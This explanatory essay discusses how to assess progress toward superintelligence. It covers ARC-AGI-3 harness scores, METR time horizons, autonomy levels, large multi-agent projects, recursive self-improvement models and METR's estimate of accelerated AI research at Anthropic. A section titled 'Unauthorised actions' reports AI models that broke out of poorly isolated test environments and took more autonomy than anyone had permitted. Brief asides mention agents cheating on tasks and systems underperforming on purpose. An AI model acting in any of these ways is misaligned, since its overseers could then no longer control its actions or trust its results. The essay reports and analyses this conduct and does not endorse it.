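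People were still far more efficient when measured by skill per dollar, though. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. A tester played about nine games per session and so earned about $14 a game, plus a $5 bonus for each game finished.

### Is the test measuring the model or the harness?

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", which is 34 percentage points higher than its score with maximum effort and the standard harness. On the games it solved both ways, the adapter runs were also about 3.7 times as fast.

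The headline goes too far, however. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same two features, preserved reasoning and summaries of old material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra got 99.9% on harder games with similar help, so most of the difference must come from the models themselves. Astra also scored eight times as high as Sol on the standard harness.

The adapter score seems fairer for comparing a model with people. With the standard harness, a model loses its private reasoning after every move and has to work out much of the game again, whereas the human testers could remember their earlier thinking. The standard score is more useful for comparing models with each other, since they all get the same interface.

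A harness can also contain a solution that the model didn't work out itself. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying a few of the public games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that this harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The researchers had presumably done some of the learning for the model.

Chollet makes a similar distinction. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses that are designed for the test or contain knowledge of its format, while accepting general settings available to every customer.

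Earlier training on similar games is harder to rule out than a custom harness. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on such games, though there is no direct evidence that it did. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than the older model on one Witness game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

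Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a single game could be an isolated setback, and Ning agreed that Opus 5 had made broader but smaller gains. If a model has practised on thousands of similar games, learning the next one in a few moves is less impressive under Chollet's definition. The same is true of people who have played video games for years.

### How much text a model needs

The gap in total experience is clearest in language. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 100,000 times as much.

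Comparing the amount of text a model learns from with the number of words a child hears is unfair to both. Children also learn from sight, touch and conversation, and evolution has prepared their brains for language. But models learn much that no 13-year-old knows, including law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages. A fairer test would measure how much text a model needs in order to learn only what a child learns.

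The BabyLM Challenge is a research competition that tests how well language models learn from at most 100 million words of text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reports that the winning models outperformed some that had trained on trillions of words. This suggests that the usual training methods use far more text than the tested skills require. The tests covered grammar and simple language understanding, so the result does not mean that a small model could replace a large one.

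A model can partly make up for having less text by going over it more often, but this takes more computation. In the 2024 competition, Hu, Mueller and colleagues found that models trained with more computation generally did better, even though the limit on text was the same.

Small models have also become better at abstract puzzles. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters (its adjustable numbers), trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. The previous year's winner scored 24%, but on the private puzzles. A small model may have trained on a huge number of practice puzzles, so its size is not evidence that it learned from little data.

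### Learning after release

People keep learning throughout their careers, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. The model can learn during a task from its context, the text it can take into account at once. When the task ends, it loses what it has learned unless software saves it.

Many agents now keep notes in files, which survive when the context fills up. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test guesses about a game with short bursts of moves, then record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. Without training on the test games, this system scored 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3's public competition leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours with no internet access.

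Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that, while playing a game, can edit its stored memories, skills and helper agents. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the ARC Prize for best paper with a simpler idea, keeping a complete history of the game and letting the model search it with code.

Changing a model's parameters during a test can also work. In the 2024 ARC Prize competition, test-time training, which briefly trains a model further on the examples in each new puzzle, helped an entry reach 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

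People finished most of these games in minutes, so the results are only weak evidence about the kind of learning a new employee does over months. Notes are good for facts and rules, such as a client's dislike of jargon, but they may be worse for skills that are hard to put into words. Unlike human memories, though, notes are easy to copy. If one agent finds a better way to handle a type of complaint, thousands of others could read its notes the same day. A large group of agents could then improve much faster than any one of them could alone, which is close to Bostrom's idea of a collective superintelligence.

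### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including AI pioneer Yann LeCun, propose making learning the main goal of AI research. They define Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as the ability to learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

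Goldfeder and colleagues first argue that human intelligence is not general. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best chess player in history, yet ordinary chess programs beat him easily. They say people call him good at chess only because other people are worse, and that humans seem general to themselves only because they cannot see their own blind spots. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, because a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

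Their case for specialising rests partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every problem. A system with limited resources will do better if it concentrates on a few tasks, as AlphaFold did with proteins. They would rather have separate AIs for predicting protein structures and doing laundry than one that does both.

Finally, they argue that adaptation is easier to measure than performance, because the time a system takes to learn a new task is a single number, while testing whether it can already do everything requires an endless list of tasks.

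The theorem is a weak argument against the breadth that superintelligence requires, because it covers every possible problem, including ones with no pattern, while the tasks people care about have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning related tasks together can help, but warn that unrelated tasks may interfere with each other. GPT-6 Astra did very well at theoretical physics, mathematics and unfamiliar games, so one model can be strong in several areas. Those results don't show whether a specialist with the same resources would beat it in each area.

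The measurement argument is better, but an examiner must still decide which new skills to test, because SAI has to be able to surpass people at *any* human task. Goldfeder and colleagues also do not say which tasks count as useful, or how to combine the time a system takes to learn with the number of examples it needs. AlphaZero, for instance, would do very well on time but very badly on the number of examples.

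### How much fast learning proves

A system could learn quickly and then stop improving at human level. Suppose an AI becomes as good as an average surgeon after watching ten operations, but never gets any better. It would have learned surgery much faster than people do without becoming a superhuman surgeon. ARC-AGI-3 cannot detect this kind of limit because it only tests whether a system can finish short games with fixed goals.

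GPT-6 Astra learns fast but has obvious weaknesses. It scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in September, yet its work for Epoch AI fell short of the standard for employees. ARC Prize also declined to call it an AGI, noting that the test's games, unlike the real world, are predictable and closed-ended. Fast learning on this test is therefore not enough to show superintelligence.

Fast learning may not be a necessary sign of superintelligence. A doctor with 30 years' experience may learn more slowly than a first-year student and still be much better at medicine. Similarly, a system that already surpassed everyone in virtually every field might seldom need to learn anything new. It could score below a bright child on Chollet's measure and still be superintelligent by the definitions Bostrom and DeepMind use.

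A superintelligent system would need to keep up as the world changed, but it might not need to learn efficiently. If it can quickly generate its own practice, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself, it may be able to learn from millions of examples in a few hours. It can't do this when examples are scarce and nobody can simulate them. In the first weeks of an epidemic, for example, there might be only 50 known patients. A system that needed a million cases to learn what doctors could learn from those 50 would be worse than the doctors at treating the new disease, however much medicine it already knew. In some cases, though, the available data fit several explanations equally well, and no learner could tell which was right.

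## Acting for long periods without supervision

A system could know a great deal and learn quickly, yet do nothing until someone types a question. How far it acts on its own depends partly on how much its owners let it do before a person has to approve, and partly on how much difficult work it can do before it goes wrong.

How long a system runs without supervision is not a reliable measure of its intelligence. A thermostat can run unsupervised for years because its job is simple. A superintelligence whose makers only let it answer questions would be allowed almost no autonomy, even if it could run a hospital.

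An AI system can also be capable of doing more of a job than it is allowed to do unsupervised. Thompson (2024), in *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, a list of possible milestones that he still updates, describes an AI agent that performed brain surgery on a mouse in October 2026. The agent chose the gene therapy, worked out where to inject it and moved the surgical arms, but a vet had to approve every irreversible step and could stop the machine with a switch.

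### Levels of autonomy

Morris and colleagues gave autonomy its own scale, separate from their levels of performance. Level 0 is a person working without AI.

| Level | Role of the AI | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool | A person controls the task and hands over routine parts | Checking grammar |
| 2 | Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | Summarising a set of documents |
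| 3 | Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals and agree on goals as they go | Training at chess with a chess program |
| 4 | Expert | The AI leads, and the person gives feedback or does smaller parts | Predicting protein structures for research |
| 5 | Agent | The AI works fully autonomously | A personal assistant that needs no oversight |

The level of autonomy people give a system is poor evidence of its ability. Better performance makes higher levels possible, but people can still choose a lower one. Even if cars could drive themselves perfectly, learners would still have to drive to pass a driving test, and some people would drive for fun. A company can also give full autonomy to a system that isn't ready for it.

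### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system completes with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its researchers estimate one:

1. They pay skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow person affects less.
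2. They run the AI agent on each task six times. A program scores most of the attempts, and staff check for cheating.
3. They fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, the curve uses the logarithm of human time, so each doubling counts as an equal step.
4. They find the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the length at which it crosses 80%.

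The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The curve has this form:

ln(chance of success ÷ chance of failure) = slope × log₂(50% horizon ÷ task length)

The left-hand side is the log-odds. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6, so that each halving of the task's length adds 0.6 to the log-odds. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives about 2.31 halvings, which puts the agent's 80% horizon at about 3.2 hours.

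| Time a skilled human needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 65% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 35% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

On the same curve, the agent would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about five minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones. But an employer deciding whether to leave an agent alone would care more about the 99% horizon than about the 16 hours.

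The name "time horizon" is misleading, because the metric measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so one might finish a 16-hour task in an afternoon. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

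METR also doesn't treat work as long just because there is a lot of it. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

### From one hour to a working week

In March 2025, METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Progress has been faster since then. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, up from about five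 for the model released two and a half months earlier.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra did not take the exact number literally. METR was running out of tasks that the model could not do. Of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. When METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. It now warns that any measurement above 16 hours on those tasks is unreliable.

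METR published new results on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold if it doubles every seven months.

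Kinniment and colleagues also conclude that these abilities are getting harder to measure. One reason is that timing three professionals on a one-week task takes three weeks of skilled work and yields a single data point. Some of them may also fail the task. Estimating the times instead takes less work but is less accurate.

Open-ended work is also harder to score than code, which a program can check. METR needs people to judge whether a research plan, for example, is any good. The models did badly on such work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

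This gap matters for unsupervised work because nobody is there to notice a bad decision. Much of the recent progress has been on tasks with checkable answers. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on such tasks. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports a doubled rate of improvement, also for well-specified work. A model could get much better at finishing a week-long project and still be poor at deciding which project to start.

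### How reliable the estimates are

The trend is more certain than any individual horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous blogger, reanalyses METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a measured 16 hours could be anything from 7 to 37.

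METR also calculates task lengths only from the times of people who succeed. Counting failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%, presumably because a task that many professionals fail is harder than the successful times suggest. A fair comparison should allow for people failing some long tasks too.

A doubling in time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, and that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If this is right, a chart of doublings overstates early progress relative to later progress.

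The biggest doubt is whether the results carry over to ordinary work. METR's tasks come with full instructions and clear criteria for success. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in that time, and someone who already knows the project would often be faster. Agents also do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

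Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the difference using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the horizons he derived from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because he had to convert the models' scores on a general capability index into METR horizons instead of using direct measurements. Even so, a conversion error would have to be enormous to explain a gap that large, and METR's own warnings about tidy tasks also suggest that its chart overstates horizons for real work.

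### What people supplied in the largest projects

Some agents now work for days at a time. Thompson summarises an example from Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, in which one engineer used the model to coordinate more than 1,000 subagents (helper agents that each do part of a job) for eight days. They began with an empty folder and built a prototype operating system that could start up a computer and had its own drivers, file storage, graphical interface and installer.

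That is a huge amount of work, but its length in METR's sense is harder to judge. Different agents can write keyboard and screen drivers almost independently, but the kernel, the core that everything else relies on, has to fit with all of them. The project is good evidence that the agents could coordinate. It is weaker evidence of initiative, because a person decided to build an operating system, programmers have published designs for decades, and a prototype has an obvious first test, which is whether the computer starts.

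In Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with parallel Claudes* (2026), the researcher Nicholas Carlini describes having 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a processor can run. The agents worked on shared code "without active human intervention", and their compiler could compile the Linux kernel.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback that kept the agents on course. When the agents tried to compile the kernel, they all ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's repairs. Carlini then had an established compiler process most of the kernel's files, so that each agent could look for faults in a different part. He wrote little or none of the compiler, but he did what a good manager does for a human team: he noticed that the agents were stuck and thought of a way to divide the work.

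Instructions can also take the place of supervision. Thompson describes a 64-hour project in which more than 300 subagents designed proteins to counteract scorpion venom. The five-person investment research team in charge had almost no background in biology and sent only five messages to get the first 180 designs. But the project began with a 35-page prompt, so counting interruptions alone would make the agents look more independent than they were.

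In mathematics, software can check the work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it in a language that lets a computer verify every step. The verifier rejects an invalid step at once, so mistakes cannot build up unnoticed when no mathematician is watching.

Few other fields have anything like this. In another of Thompson's examples, 48 agents spent a night searching aerial laser scans of the Mexican jungle and identified what seemed to be an unrecorded Maya site. They checked the archaeological literature and drafted a report to the national institute, which replied that it did not know of the site. The site was real, but archaeologists had already mapped it in a 2025 paper that the agents missed.

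### Unauthorised actions

In 2026, AI models also took unauthorised actions outside their test environments several times. Elon Musk cited such incidents as part of his argument that AI had reached the "singularity", the point beyond which people can no longer predict or control its progress.

Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, disagrees. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he blames the companies for failing to isolate their systems properly, which he says other organisations do routinely. He and his colleagues designed such a secure system for confidential data in Britain's National Health Service. He said of one case, "There's no evidence that this was anything relating to artificial superintelligence," and he found the model's actions tedious and unsophisticated.

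Poor configuration explains why nothing stopped the models, though exploiting a mistake still takes some skill. A system well short of superintelligence would probably do the same thing quite often if the barriers were weak and it kept trying whatever might complete its task, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Getting past barriers that independent experts had tested and believed secure would be stronger evidence, but mainly of exceptional ability in computer security.

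These incidents are more informative about control than about superintelligence, since people of ordinary intelligence often exceed their authority at work. They show that a system can take more autonomy than anyone has permitted, which is a good reason to worry about it whether or not it is superintelligent.

### Comparing agents with employees

Most people with jobs can work for months without close supervision. A doctoral student, for example, may see a supervisor once a fortnight and still finish a three-year project. Working this way takes reliability, planning and the sense to ask for help when something is wrong. The ability would be very valuable in an AI, but it would not by itself be a sign of superintelligence.

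METR's method mostly uses tasks that skilled people have completed. As with the Remote Labor Index, a perfect score would only show that a model had matched competent professionals, so a long time horizon is far from enough to show superintelligence.

A short time horizon is better evidence against superintelligence than a long one is for it, provided the system is not underperforming on purpose. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform a research field on a ten-year problem, which a system that lost track of its plan after the equivalent of a week's work could not do. A superintelligence would also have to handle long tasks in virtually every field. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model that can complete a week-long programming task might fail at an hour-long task of another kind.

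The relevant measure of a task's length is how long it would take people. A speed superintelligence might do the equivalent of a year's human research in ten minutes, then sit idle until it is given another question. A test that counted only the hours a system worked alone would rank it below much less capable systems that run for longer.

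## Improving itself and designing its successors

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, as Klainerman (2026) recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* The writer Vernor Vinge later added that each generation of machines would produce its successor in less time than the one before.

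Almost by definition, a system that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work will very probably surpass them at AI research. This does not mean that progress will speed up. A machine might be twice as good at research as the people who built it and still take longer to build its successor, because the next improvement is four times as hard to find.

### Four kinds of self-improvement

People use the word "self-improvement" for four different things.

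| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Practice within a fixed method | A system gets better at a task, using a learning method that people designed | AlphaZero playing chess against itself |
| Assistance to researchers | People run the research and AI does part of the work | Coding agents at AI companies |
| Full automation | AI does all the research, at whatever pace | None so far |
| Compounding loop | Each gain in AI makes later gains come faster | None confirmed |

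AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without getting any better at learning. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy calls improvement within a fixed method "weak" and reserves "strong" for systems that become better at improving themselves. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses this classification to put nearly all current language models and agents in the weak group, and says that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong one.

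A few research systems come close to this kind of self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own software and tests each change on programming problems. Some of its changes also make it better at making later changes. In 2025 its developers reported that its success rate on a set of real software faults had risen from 20% to 50%. But the language model inside it stayed the same, and people chose the tests. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve proposes and tests better algorithms, including one used in training the language models it runs on. DeepMind reported that this algorithm cut training time by 1%, which is useful but far too small to set off an intelligence explosion.

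Most loops of this kind soon level off. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers but stops improving them after a few rounds. Without an outside check, a model that revises its own reasoning often makes it worse. Training each generation of models on text from the previous one can also cause "model collapse", in which the text becomes less and less varied. An outside test, such as whether a program runs, avoids some of these problems, which is probably one reason self-improvement has gone furthest in coding.

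### When a loop speeds up

Even fully automating AI research does not guarantee that progress will accelerate. Suppose that AI does all the research on better AI software and that the number of chips stays the same. Doubling software efficiency, the amount of work the chips can do with the current software, then doubles the AI workforce. But improvements also get harder to find over time. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far.

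With *r* = 2, one doubling of efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Each doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before. But the AI workforce is now twice as large, so it finishes in 1.41 ÷ 2, or 0.71, of the time. For any value of *r*:

time for next doubling ÷ time for last doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes a year, the next four go as follows.

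| *r* | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 2.8 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 31 years |

In the last row, AI does all the research and never stops improving itself, yet progress keeps slowing. In the top row, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises with the quantity that is growing. Nothing physical can grow without limit, so they expect obstacles to bend the curve into an S shape long before then. Nobody knows when those obstacles would start to slow the automation of AI research, which they say has only just begun.

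### The reproduction number

In reality, people still do much of the research. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, allows for this with a number like the one epidemiologists use. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average. In Burtsev's model, a gain in AI grows from one generation to the next if this number is above 1:

reproduction number = share transmitted × research gain ÷ hardening

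The research gain is the amount by which better AI could raise the productivity of later AI research. The share transmitted is the fraction of that gain that still reaches the next system after review, testing and training. Hardening is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult.

In an example with invented figures, AI becomes 1% cheaper at a fixed set of research tasks, which could make later research 1% more productive. Only half of that productivity gain is realized, because people are slow to check the AI's results. The improvement also makes the next one 0.6% harder to find. The reproduction number is 0.5 × 1 ÷ 0.6, or 0.83, which is below 1, so the effect of the gain dies away. If the laboratory then speeds up its checks so that 90% of the gain is realized, the number rises to 1.5 and the effect grows, even though the AI is no more capable than before.

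The model with *r* is the special case of this one in which the whole gain gets through and hardening equals 1/*r*, so the reproduction number is *r*.

Burtsev concludes that fast progress does not prove that a loop is compounding, because hiring more people and buying more chips speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. A loop whose reproduction number has just passed 1 may also look like ordinary progress at first. To tell the difference, an examiner has to measure the research gain and the hardening over several generations of AI rather than rely on a steep rise in benchmark scores.

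The time between generations limits how fast gains can compound. If a laboratory needs six months to train a new model and put it to work, a reproduction number of 1.5 can multiply a gain by at most 1.5 every six months, or 2.25 a year, however many chips the laboratory adds. The reproduction number can also fall, because good ideas within one general approach run out. A loop that was accelerating then slows down unless someone finds a new approach.

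Laboratories also learn from each other. Suppose two laboratories each have a number of 0.7 on their own and gain another 0.4 from the other's advances. Neither could sustain a loop alone, but together each reaches 1.1, which is enough to sustain one. Looking at one laboratory at a time could therefore miss a loop that spans the industry.

### Computing power for experiments

AI research takes more than thinking and coding. Researchers also have to test their ideas by training models, which uses scarce chips.

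Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a standard formula from economics in which labour and computing power count equally:

rate of discovery = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If labour and computing power count equally towards research, a laboratory needs nine times the labour to triple its rate of discovery with the same chips. If labour counts for 70% and computing power for 30%, it needs 4.8 times the labour. On the most pessimistic view, experiments are a strict bottleneck and extra labour barely helps. These assumptions lead to very different forecasts, and until recently there was little data from inside a leading laboratory to choose between them.

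### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

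The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Recent speed compared with earlier speed |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
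| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made nearly two years' progress in one year. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR said the link to wider real-world ability was uncertain. The best models also score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure.

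METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". Of the four kinds above, Anthropic had reached very effective assistance but not full automation.

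Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. An outsider would need roughly this information to calculate Burtsev's reproduction number, so the published figures show that progress is faster but not whether it is compounding.

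### Other explanations for the speed-up

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short notes that the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, proposes a simpler cause. OpenAI's progress on the public Epoch index became roughly twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which it trained to work through problems step by step. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their progress became roughly twice as fast in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later.

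This fits the public data well, and METR accepts that other factors mattered in late 2025. But a new training method should raise the speed only once, while help from AI should raise it again as the models improve. One year of data is too little to tell the two explanations apart. The material Anthropic removed includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up.

Part of the 1.9 may also come from a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that it also fitted a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a jump alone might explain the models Anthropic has released, but not its unreleased ones, which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In both analyses, the jump doesn't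 explain all of the acceleration. Epoch AI, which studied the earlier speed-up of 2024, cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to check, and the same could be true of the later speed-up.

### How much work AI must be doing

If AI really has doubled the speed of progress, it must have multiplied the labour of Anthropic's researchers by much more than two. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, reasons as follows:

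1. Capability depends on better software and on more training compute. Compute has not sped up, so software must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
2. With the same chips for experiments, the square-root formula means that this takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month. By now the figure may be about ten.

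She compares a tenfold increase to researchers living ten days for every day that passes outside. That is more useful than ten times the staff, because people in a larger team get in each other's way.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, close to her estimate. But people are poor judges of this. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI, the median participant reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR (2026) had also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey in it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

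Controlled experiments would be better, but they are becoming hard to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials by METR. The first, in early 2025, found that AI tools made experienced programmers 20% slower. The second, with newer tools, gave unreliable results, mainly because many programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Their refusal suggests that the tools had become much more useful, but it also means that the trial probably left out the people who gained most from AI.

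Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more doubtful that it will compound. He breaks the feedback loop into three steps: better AI has to supply more research labour, the labour has to add up to more research in total, and the research has to produce better AI.

METR's findings convinced him that the link from better AI to more labour is much stronger than he had thought. The link from labour to total research is less certain. A doubling of speed without extra computing power rules out a strict bottleneck so far, but a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow progress later. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger models, which would delay their use until training runs grow. He is unsure whether the loop will compound, but even if it does not, he expects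 full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

### Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's own accounts

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its research progress, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This and the earlier statement could both be true. If research is getting harder and AI is supplying the extra effort, then AI is essential to progress even though progress is no faster. Kavukcuoglu may also have been referring to models that DeepMind released after October, or counting ordinary assistance to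 researchers as recursive self-improvement.

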